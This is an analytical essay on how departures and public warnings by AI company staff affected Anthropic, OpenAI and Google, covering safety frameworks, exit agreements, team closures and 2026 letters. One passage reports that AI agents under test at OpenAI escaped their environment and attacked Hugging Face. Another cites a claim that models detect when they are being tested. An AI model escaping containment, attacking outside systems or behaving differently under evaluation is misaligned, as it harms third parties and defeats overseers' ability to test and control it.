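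OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic's policy. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* dates the company's Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks from its models, to the same month. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, about eight months after Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic claims credit for encouraging both frameworks, which it describes as broadly similar and as having appeared within a few months.

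The order in which companies published their safety frameworks fits Amodei's prediction, but governments were also pressing for such frameworks. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, after Anthropic published its framework and before OpenAI did. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Most of the later adopters may have been keeping that promise, and would probably have published something even if Anthropic had never existed.

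The case that OpenAI copied Anthropic is stronger. Amodei says that when Anthropic published its RSP, people at other companies pushed harder for something similar. If he is right, exit from one company strengthened voice in another, because employees who could point to a competitor's published policy no longer had to prove that such a policy was practical. But OpenAI's framework appeared only three months later, which is a short time to write one from scratch, so OpenAI may already have been working on it. Drafts and internal messages from the autumn of 2023 would settle this. Without them, the most likely reading is that Anthropic influenced the timing and form of OpenAI's framework more than whether OpenAI produced one.

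The practice no longer depends on companies imitating each other. California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic also points to the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for this regulation. If so, helping to lay that foundation may be the founders' most durable achievement.

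### Where engineers moved

Anthropic also seems to have given staff at other companies a real alternative. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports an analysis of technology industry employment by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1.

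| Company | Share of recent hires who stayed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

A ratio of moves is hard to interpret without knowing how many staff each company had. If 40 engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic and 5 went back, the ratio would be eight to one. But if OpenAI had four times as many engineers, each would have been only twice as likely to move as an engineer at Anthropic. The retention figures are also hard to interpret. Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to more than 900 that year, so many of its recent hires had hardly had time to leave. DeepMind reportedly bound some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, which would raise its retention figure whatever its staff thought of the company.

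The figures also don't include people's motives for moving. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's approach to safety when he left for Anthropic in 2024. Others may have moved for the autonomy, the flexible hours or the chance to work on Anthropic's Claude models, which were popular with software developers. Later reports name individuals but don't give rates. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* notes that in 2026 Google lost the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer to OpenAI. A source told Axios that Amodei worries about recruits who come for the money and not the mission.

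Anthropic improved the outside options of many people at OpenAI, including some who cared little about safety. This would restrain OpenAI only if the company changed its conduct to keep them, and it could pay them more instead. Nolan cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and equity increases of $20 million or more, to stop staff joining Sutskever's new company. A counteroffer like this makes leaving less attractive without changing anything an employee might have objected to.

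### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics reply that the founders made AI more dangerous by adding another strong competitor. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* extends the criticism to their time at OpenAI, where most of the eight people it discusses worked directly on scaling up or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3 before founding, leading or advising Anthropic. It concedes that Sutskever officially directed the scaling. Still, the people who left knew how to make models more capable and continued to do so after leaving.

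One reason the founders gave for building large models was that models of different sizes have different safety problems. Daniela Amodei said in 2022 that researchers who worked only with small models would miss some of these problems. For example, small language models gave confused answers to questions they could not handle, while larger ones gave falsehoods that were harder to detect. This is a good reason to have access to large models, but it does less to justify selling them.

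Amodei says Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to start a race. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic lost an early lead by waiting, and the delay seems to have given the world very little extra time, which is a problem for any company that tries to restrain its competitors by example.

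*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Shortly before leaving OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished companies working for the market from those working for the public good, and gave the ideal mix as 75% public good and 25% market. Revenue can't show how a company divides its effort, but a company with this much revenue has a great deal to lose by stopping. So do its founders, whose combined stakes Fortune put at $200 billion in 2026, though they have pledged to give away 80%. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amodei admits that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

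Anthropic probably sped up the race somewhat, but nobody can observe a world without it, so there is no good basis for estimating by how much. DeepMind and Google had large language models by early 2022, as did developers in China, South Korea and Israel, so OpenAI would have had competitors without Anthropic. Anthropic's effect is easiest to see in programming. By mid-2025 its models were ahead of OpenAI's and Google's best on important software engineering tests, and a company that falls behind in a profitable market has a reason to hurry.

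### What OpenAI lost

The other charge is that OpenAI lost its strongest internal critics, much as the school in Hirschman's example lost the parents who would have complained loudest. In the December 2020 announcement, Altman described making AI safer as a key part of Mira Murati's new job, which also included commercial work on products and partnerships.

How much OpenAI lost when the critics left depends on how much influence they had. In the reported disputes, they got their way on who would work on the language models and secured Amodei's promotion. By Amodei's own account, they had much less say over governance and releases. The dispute about feedback to the board suggests that Altman was losing patience with them, so they might not have lasted much longer if they had tried to stay.

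The founders' absence may have mattered most in November 2023. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics*, a post on his personal blog, that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it offered Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger with Anthropic, and that he declined both. If so, the directors had to approach a competitor to find a leader they trusted. If Amodei had still been at OpenAI, they would have had a senior researcher who knew the staff. But he would still have faced Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees and the protest letter that 747 of them signed, and the directors would still have had to explain why they had dismissed Altman.

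### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the original RSP, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped this promise in February 2026, when it replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

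An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". On balance, GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in its policy that it would not follow in practice. But it worries that competitors will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

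Amodei's theory of a race to the top was that other companies would have to match Anthropic's standards. They did publish frameworks, but Anthropic moved towards its competitors on pausing, which counts against the theory. The laws that grew out of the frameworks help less with pausing, since a duty to publish a plan for managing a risk is much weaker than a promise to stop.

OpenAI can use the same reasoning as Anthropic. A company that will pause only with a significant lead is less likely to have one when a competitor with $65 billion in revenue is close behind. By founding that competitor, Amodei and his colleagues made it harder for OpenAI to justify a pause, but they also made losing staff more damaging to OpenAI. They could hardly have done one without the other, because both effects come from OpenAI having a strong rival.

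Version 3.0 adds Risk Reports and Roadmaps, which Anthropic now publishes and GovAI hopes other developers will adopt. Their response will be a fairer test of whether they copy Anthropic than the frameworks of 2023 and 2024 were, provided that no government requires the documents first. Anthropic has also begun to lose worried staff of its own. NDTV reported that one of them, the researcher Jacob Coxon, quit in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans.

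### Could anyone do it again?

Two of the best-known people to leave OpenAI have since founded companies. Sutskever raised $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Murati raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025. Anthropic's first announced funding round, in May 2021, was $124 million, about one-sixteenth of what Murati raised.

Mira Murati's founding team did not stay together. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that her cofounders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with early member Sam Schoenholz. Andrew Tulloch had already gone to Meta. Lilian Weng later became the fourth cofounder to leave within a year, also rejoining OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence lost one of its cofounders, Daniel Gross, to Meta.

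A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Established companies can offer large cash salaries and shares that staff can sell sooner. They also have far more computing power and, as very large customers, get priority when they buy chips. In 2019 and 2020, Anthropic's founders studied models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. By 2025, Amodei described companies that spent billions on research and development. A small group with a good idea could reach the frontier in 2021 but probably can't now.

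AI founders may leave their companies partly because starting one is still easy. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* argues that they raise money so readily, and can sell some of their shares so early, that little holds them when a better offer arrives. Many are researchers by temperament who would rather not run a business. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, moved to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, according to *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*.

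Neither new company closely resembles Anthropic. Murati's company does not appear to have begun as a protest over safety, so its staff had less reason to turn down a good offer from OpenAI. Sutskever's is the better comparison, since he has said it might release nothing until it finds a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable. It has lost one prominent founder rather than a whole group, which is some evidence that a shared purpose helps a company keep people. But a company with no product puts little commercial pressure on OpenAI, whatever it discovers. An OpenAI researcher who wants their departure to strengthen a competitor would do better to join an established one.

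## What did the 2024 safety resignations change at OpenAI?

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. At least a dozen people who worked on AI safety left OpenAI that year. They left one at a time, and no company had offered to hire them all, so their resignations are a better test of ordinary exit than the walkout threat of 2023 or the founding of Anthropic. Soon after Leike left, OpenAI made one large concession, but it concerned the contracts that departing employees had to sign, not how the company built its models.

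### Who left and what they said

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. On 15 May 2024 Leike posted only the words "I resigned". Two days later he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "until we finally reached a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had also quit in protest, in April. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (Piper 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*).

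Others who left gave different reasons. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. Six months earlier he had sent the board a memo accusing Sam Altman of lying, so his farewell message is poor evidence of what he thought. John Schulman, a cofounder, said he wanted to do more hands-on alignment research and was not leaving because he lacked support. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, but he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, so his departure doesn't count as exit, though some lists of people who left include him.

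Most of the rest gave no public reason at the time. William Saunders, who worked on Superalignment, resigned in February and answered "no comment" when asked why. By August he and Kokotajlo had written to a Californian state senator that OpenAI's complaints about the senator's AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith". Todor Markov also left in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that in a later court declaration he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees. Others who left silently may therefore also have had complaints, though some may simply have wanted a different job.

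Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) contains the best-known estimate of the losses. Kokotajlo told her that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left by August. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". An OpenAI spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the estimate, replying that the company was proud of its record on safe AI systems and thought "rigorous debate" crucial.

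Kokotajlo had been gone for four months by then, and his estimate depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. The Superalignment team still had about 25 members after its leaders resigned. By his estimate, that would leave only a handful of people doing AGI safety work elsewhere in the company, so he was probably using a narrow definition. But the size of the fall looks about right, since Kokotajlo's figures imply about 14 departures and Goldman names 12, including his.

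### How the exit papers kept leavers quiet

Departing employees' contracts explain much of their silence. Piper revealed in Vox on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking them to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many was worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

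Five days later, Vox published some of the documents. In one letter, OpenAI told departing employees with vested shares that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep the shares. In two cases, the papers expired after only seven days. When employees asked for more time, OpenAI representatives resisted and reminded them that not signing could affect their equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

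One departing employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then sent him papers threatening instead to exclude him from future tender offers, which are share sales that a private company arranges for current and former staff, who otherwise have few ways to sell. He would have kept his shares but might not have been able to sell them for years. The documents that set up OpenAI's holding company, which Altman signed in April 2023, gave it sole discretion over who could sell and let it reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

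These terms made it very expensive to resign publicly. Someone with $2 million in vested shares could lose all of them by saying publicly why they had left, but would keep them by signing and leaving quietly.

Not everyone who signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement felt threatened by it. One former employee recalls in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that it almost certainly never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their shares or stop them from selling. They had thought a strict reading of the clause was too absurd to be the intended one, and more recent legal advice suggested that the agreement was probably unenforceable. But an unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet, because they would have to risk their savings to test it.

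### What OpenAI withdrew, and why

The day after the first article, Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". He invited former employees who were worried about their agreements to contact him. On 22 May, the day Vox published the documents with his signature, he and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

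On 23 May OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions. In a memo to former employees that CNBC saw, it promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce the ban on criticism unless the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Under the memo's wording, Kokotajlo would keep the shares he thought he had given up.

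A month later OpenAI changed its rules on share sales. Fortune (2024) reports that earlier tender offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. The penalty made it less attractive to leave for a competitor, the kind of departure that would hurt OpenAI most. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) first reported the new rules, which let current and former employees take part equally.

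Publicity probably did more than the departures to win these concessions. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted to staff that the equity provision had existed since 2019. OpenAI kept it as the founders of Anthropic and many others left, then dropped it six days after the first Vox article. Kwon also said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, around the time Kokotajlo resigned. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign may have alerted them to it, but OpenAI announced no change until reporters had the story.

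But the reporters could not have written that story without former employees, who gave Vox many of the documents. Kokotajlo also confirmed publicly what refusing to sign had cost him, and the sudden departure of Sutskever and Leike made people ask why nobody who had left would talk. Five years of quiet exits had achieved nothing on this issue before former employees spoke to the press.

Current staff also had a personal stake in the terms. Almost everyone at OpenAI owned shares and would eventually leave, so the clause threatened the engineers who built its products as much as its safety researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that employees had been raising concerns since the first article. In the game described earlier, OpenAI gave up something of modest value to avoid angering staff whose departure would have badly hurt the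 company. More safety research would have been a larger concession, and far fewer employees had a personal stake in it.

Whether Altman knew about the terms remains disputed. His signature shows that he should have known, though chief executives sign many documents they don't read closely. Markov told the court that Altman had lied about how much he knew. But Markov was by then working for Anthropic, and he filed his declaration in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

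Outside pressure continued through the summer. In June, staff published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to the authorities (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). In August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for copies of any agreements it had revised.

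In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked OpenAI to promise that it would not punish critics by excluding them from share sales. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not address their request. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), it also confirmed that it would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements. It had already told former employees this, so the senators got little new beyond having the commitment on the record.

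### The end of the Superalignment team

Leike had complained that his team was short of computing power. After he resigned, OpenAI closed the team instead of giving it more computing power, and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company.

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to that amount. They said it received a far smaller share in each quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for more between budgets. One of the six said that nobody had explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the rest in the fourth year.

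OpenAI later told the senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, which partly supports this claim. But it described the purpose as aligning superintelligence, and most work on making current products safe would not count towards that. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for 20% of the 2023 amount of computing power. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold by 2027, for example, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total.

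OpenAI created a safety and security committee the same month to make recommendations on critical decisions. Altman was one of its first members, which made it a weak check on him. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into a board committee without Altman, gave it the power to delay a release, and had it chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who had joined the board in August. None of the employees who resigned is known to have asked for a committee, and OpenAI had several reasons to reassure the public that spring, so the committee was at most a partial concession to them. Still, the board committee had more formal power over releases than Leike's research team ever had.

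### Did OpenAI get worse once its critics had gone?

The Superalignment team comes closest to Hirschman's failing school, which declined further once its most demanding parents had left. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

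If the five are right, losing its best advocate hurt the team, as Hirschman would predict. But Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI when Altman returned, and resigned six months later. His failed attempt to use voice against Altman caused most of the damage before his formal exit.

Kokotajlo described a similar loss of influence among the people who stayed. He told Goldman there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had more say over what could be published. He could have seen some of this himself before he left in April, but his account of the later months must have come from friends still at the company.

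OpenAI has since closed or reorganised several other safety teams. It dissolved its AGI readiness team when Brundage left. In February 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, whose job was to keep AI systems safe and trustworthy, and gave the members other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist but had left that post by August.

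The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that different people are now responsible for different risks, so they disagree mainly about whether a team still exists.

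OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the change would bring "deeper integration" between safety work and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. This could be an improvement, because engineers may never read a separate team's warnings, and specialists who work beside them may notice problems sooner. But those specialists may also find it harder to stop a release that their colleagues have spent months preparing. Much depends on whether Jain can overrule those colleagues, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

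Closing a team is weak evidence that safety declined, since its members may continue the same work elsewhere, as some of the Superalignment researchers did. The closures also depend less on departures than Hirschman's theory would suggest. OpenAI closed the Superalignment and AGI readiness teams when their leaders resigned, but it broke up Achiam's team and Dylan Scandinaro's Preparedness team while both leaders were still at the company.

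Commercial pressure may explain the later team closures better than the resignations do. By August 2026 OpenAI's annual revenue was running at more than $40 billion, the company was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". OpenAI might well have reorganised these teams even if everyone who left in 2024 had stayed. A count of the researchers and computing power devoted to safety each year since 2023 would test the prediction much better than a list of team names, but OpenAI has not published one.

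### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI probably still had people willing and able to argue for caution after the resignations, since it stopped some of its most valuable work in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework.

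OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company later paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

By 18 August OpenAI had still not restarted many of the training runs and tests that involved Astra, because they did not meet its new security standard. It acknowledged that this work had greatly delayed its frontier research and added great cost. Delays are expensive for a company competing with Anthropic, which already had higher revenue, CTech reported. An OpenAI spokesperson has since described such restraint as general practice, saying that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according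 to Gulf News' *AI safety debate intensifies as former OpenAI staff calls for stricter oversight*. The pauses are strong evidence that OpenAI still exercised some caution after the resignations.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that staff are still using voice successfully, because OpenAI has not said who asked for them or who approved them. The attack may have frightened its leaders enough that no one had to persuade them. They also had reason to fear regulators and investors. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Altman about the incidents. He wrote again on 2 September, calling OpenAI's reply insufficient. OpenAI had restricted its models before his first letter, so Casar did not cause the first pause, though pressure like his may have influenced the later ones.

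Former employees may also have had some influence through rules they helped write before leaving. David Robinson, for example, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and resigned in 2026. The framework set a danger level in advance, which made it easier for later employees to argue for a delay because they could point to a threshold the company had already accepted.

When Leike resigned in 2024, he wrote that OpenAI should put much more effort into security, monitoring and alignment, among other things. In August 2026 OpenAI named the same three as the basis of its approach, and admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. It estimated that the expanded monitoring would need about 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. Any safety researcher might have drawn up a similar list, so the match doesn't show that Leike's resignation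 had a delayed effect. OpenAI said it acted because of the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra.

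## Do public warnings by staff change anything?

Hirschman's school story suggests that an AI company would grow quieter as its critics leave. But he later studied a case where departures had the opposite effect. In East Germany in 1989, large numbers of citizens fled to the West while crowds protested in the main cities. Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) that flight and protest together brought down the communist regime.

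### How leaving set off protest in East Germany

In Leipzig, people waiting for permission to emigrate gathered outside a church and chanted "We want out". On 4 September someone shouted back "I'm staying here", according to passages of Hirschman's article reprinted in *albert hirschman on liberalism and nationalism*. A week later a crowd was chanting "We're staying here". Activists told Hirschman that the chant could mean they would stay although they disliked it, or that the government would not get rid of them. The two groups were somewhat hostile to each other at first, but eventually united under the slogan "We are the people". In Dresden, police cleared would-be emigrants from the area around the station, which set off riots. Within five days the crowd had chosen representatives to speak for it.

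Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that mass emigration from East Germany gave protesters an obvious occasion to gather. He thinks emigration encourages protest only up to a certain level.

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, shows why exit can have both effects. Suppose managers and staff are dividing something worth 1. If the staff leave, they get s and the managers get m. Because s + m is less than 1, both sides can gain if the staff stay. Staff who have not organised get only s, because managers offer them just enough to keep them. Staff who organise, at a cost of w, can bargain. Gehlbach assumes the two sides then split the gain equally, which gives the staff (1 + s − m)/2 before subtracting w. Organising is therefore worthwhile when w < (1 − s − m)/2.

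With s = 0.3 and m = 0.2, staff get 0.3 if they don't organise and 0.55 if they do, so they organise if it costs less than 0.25. If better job offers raise s to 0.5, staff get 0.5 if they don't organise and 0.65 if they do, so they organise only if it costs less than 0.15. Better offers therefore improve staff's terms either way but make them less likely to organise. However, offers from a rival whose gain hurts the managers also lower m, and if m falls by more than s rises, staff become more likely to organise.

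Leaving East Germany became easier in 1989, which on its own should have discouraged protest. But the departures also damaged the government, lowering m, and they probably lowered w by showing those who stayed how many others were unhappy. A public resignation could do the same inside a company. It is a much weaker signal, though, because colleagues learn less from one researcher leaving than East Germans did from thousands of people crossing the border. A company can also dismiss anyone who joins in.

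### The resignations of February and October 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in The New York Times that she was leaving because the company was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected it to break those promises because advertising revenue would give it a strong incentive to do so.

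Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted at least four prominent departures from AI companies that week, but two of those leaving, cofounders of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted friendly farewells and did not publicly protest. Tech Brew doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" before disappearing would stop anyone. This is a fair criticism of Sharma's letter but not of Hitzig's article. Hitzig named a product and explained why she expected promises about it to fail, so readers can check later whether she was right.

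David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches at OpenAI, also made a specific complaint. In an October article in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he objected to the company's habit of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Financial Express reported that he wanted AI companies to bring in safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and called for new science that could keep autonomous systems under control. A company could start hiring those experts right away, but it can't guarantee that the research will succeed.

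### What Jacob Coxon said, and who backed him

Jacob Coxon reached far more people than any of them. On 8 September he posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote in the opening lines, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced that evening. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

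He said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful with the technology (Nolan (2026) quotes both criticisms in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic's founders had used much the same argument to justify building a competitor to OpenAI.

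*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A week later the main post had over 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Views count how often a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it will be much smaller. But CNN, CBS and Fox News all interviewed him, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

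Coxon's account is better evidence of what people inside the companies believe than of anything the companies have done wrong. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that colleagues were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing ahead. He said models could now detect when someone was testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust.

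Two of his former colleagues publicly supported him on those beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said developers kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

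Neither man endorsed everything Coxon had said. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger thought Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's claim that the company was not acting responsibly. But both men confirmed, while still working at Anthropic, that the fear of extinction was sincere.

The episode slightly resembles the Leipzig protests, in that a departure prompted people who were staying to speak. Coxon had the audience and could speak without offending an employer, while Hubinger and Marks added closer knowledge of the company, though they still had jobs to lose. However, two managers posting on X is much smaller than a mass protest, and they made no demand of Anthropic.

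Neither company answered Coxon at first. Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* that neither had replied to requests for comment from NPR, the American public radio network. Later that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the pace of AI development.

### Protest at Google, 2018 and 2026

Staff have won a clear victory before, most of them without leaving. In April 2018 The New York Times reported that more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen people resigned over it, according to Gizmodo. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. The contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, so the company gave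 up little to satisfy thousands of employees.

The victory lasted until February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Google later signed another deal with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said this deal had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He won the support of more than 250 employees for a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative, as NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reported. Google did not accept the limits he wanted, and he announced his resignation in July.

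Google replied that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answered that nothing bound Google to those commitments. The 2026 petition had less than a tenth as many signatures as the 2018 letter, which may be why Google felt able to refuse. Military work may also have become more valuable to the company, and two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

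### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest collective statement by AI staff appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow all frontier AI development. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were referring to AI systems that start designing their own successors faster than people can understand or control, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

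*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the request, and by September the total had passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Because Amodei and Pachocki signed, Anthropic and OpenAI had in effect endorsed the request.

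When bosses sign a letter, that largely solves the problem of who dares to sign first, but it also suggests that the letter asks very little of them. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible. The signatories addressed the government because a company that slows alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals, and because somebody neutral would have to check that the others had slowed too.

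Anthropic had already taken this position in June, when it called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic's staff were therefore supporting company policy when they signed. The letter is better evidence that employees and executives at competing companies agreed than that employees changed an executive's mind.

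The government did not agree to help slow AI. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Later in September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Those talks could eventually produce the tools the signatories wanted.

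### Did Coxon prompt Amodei's essay?

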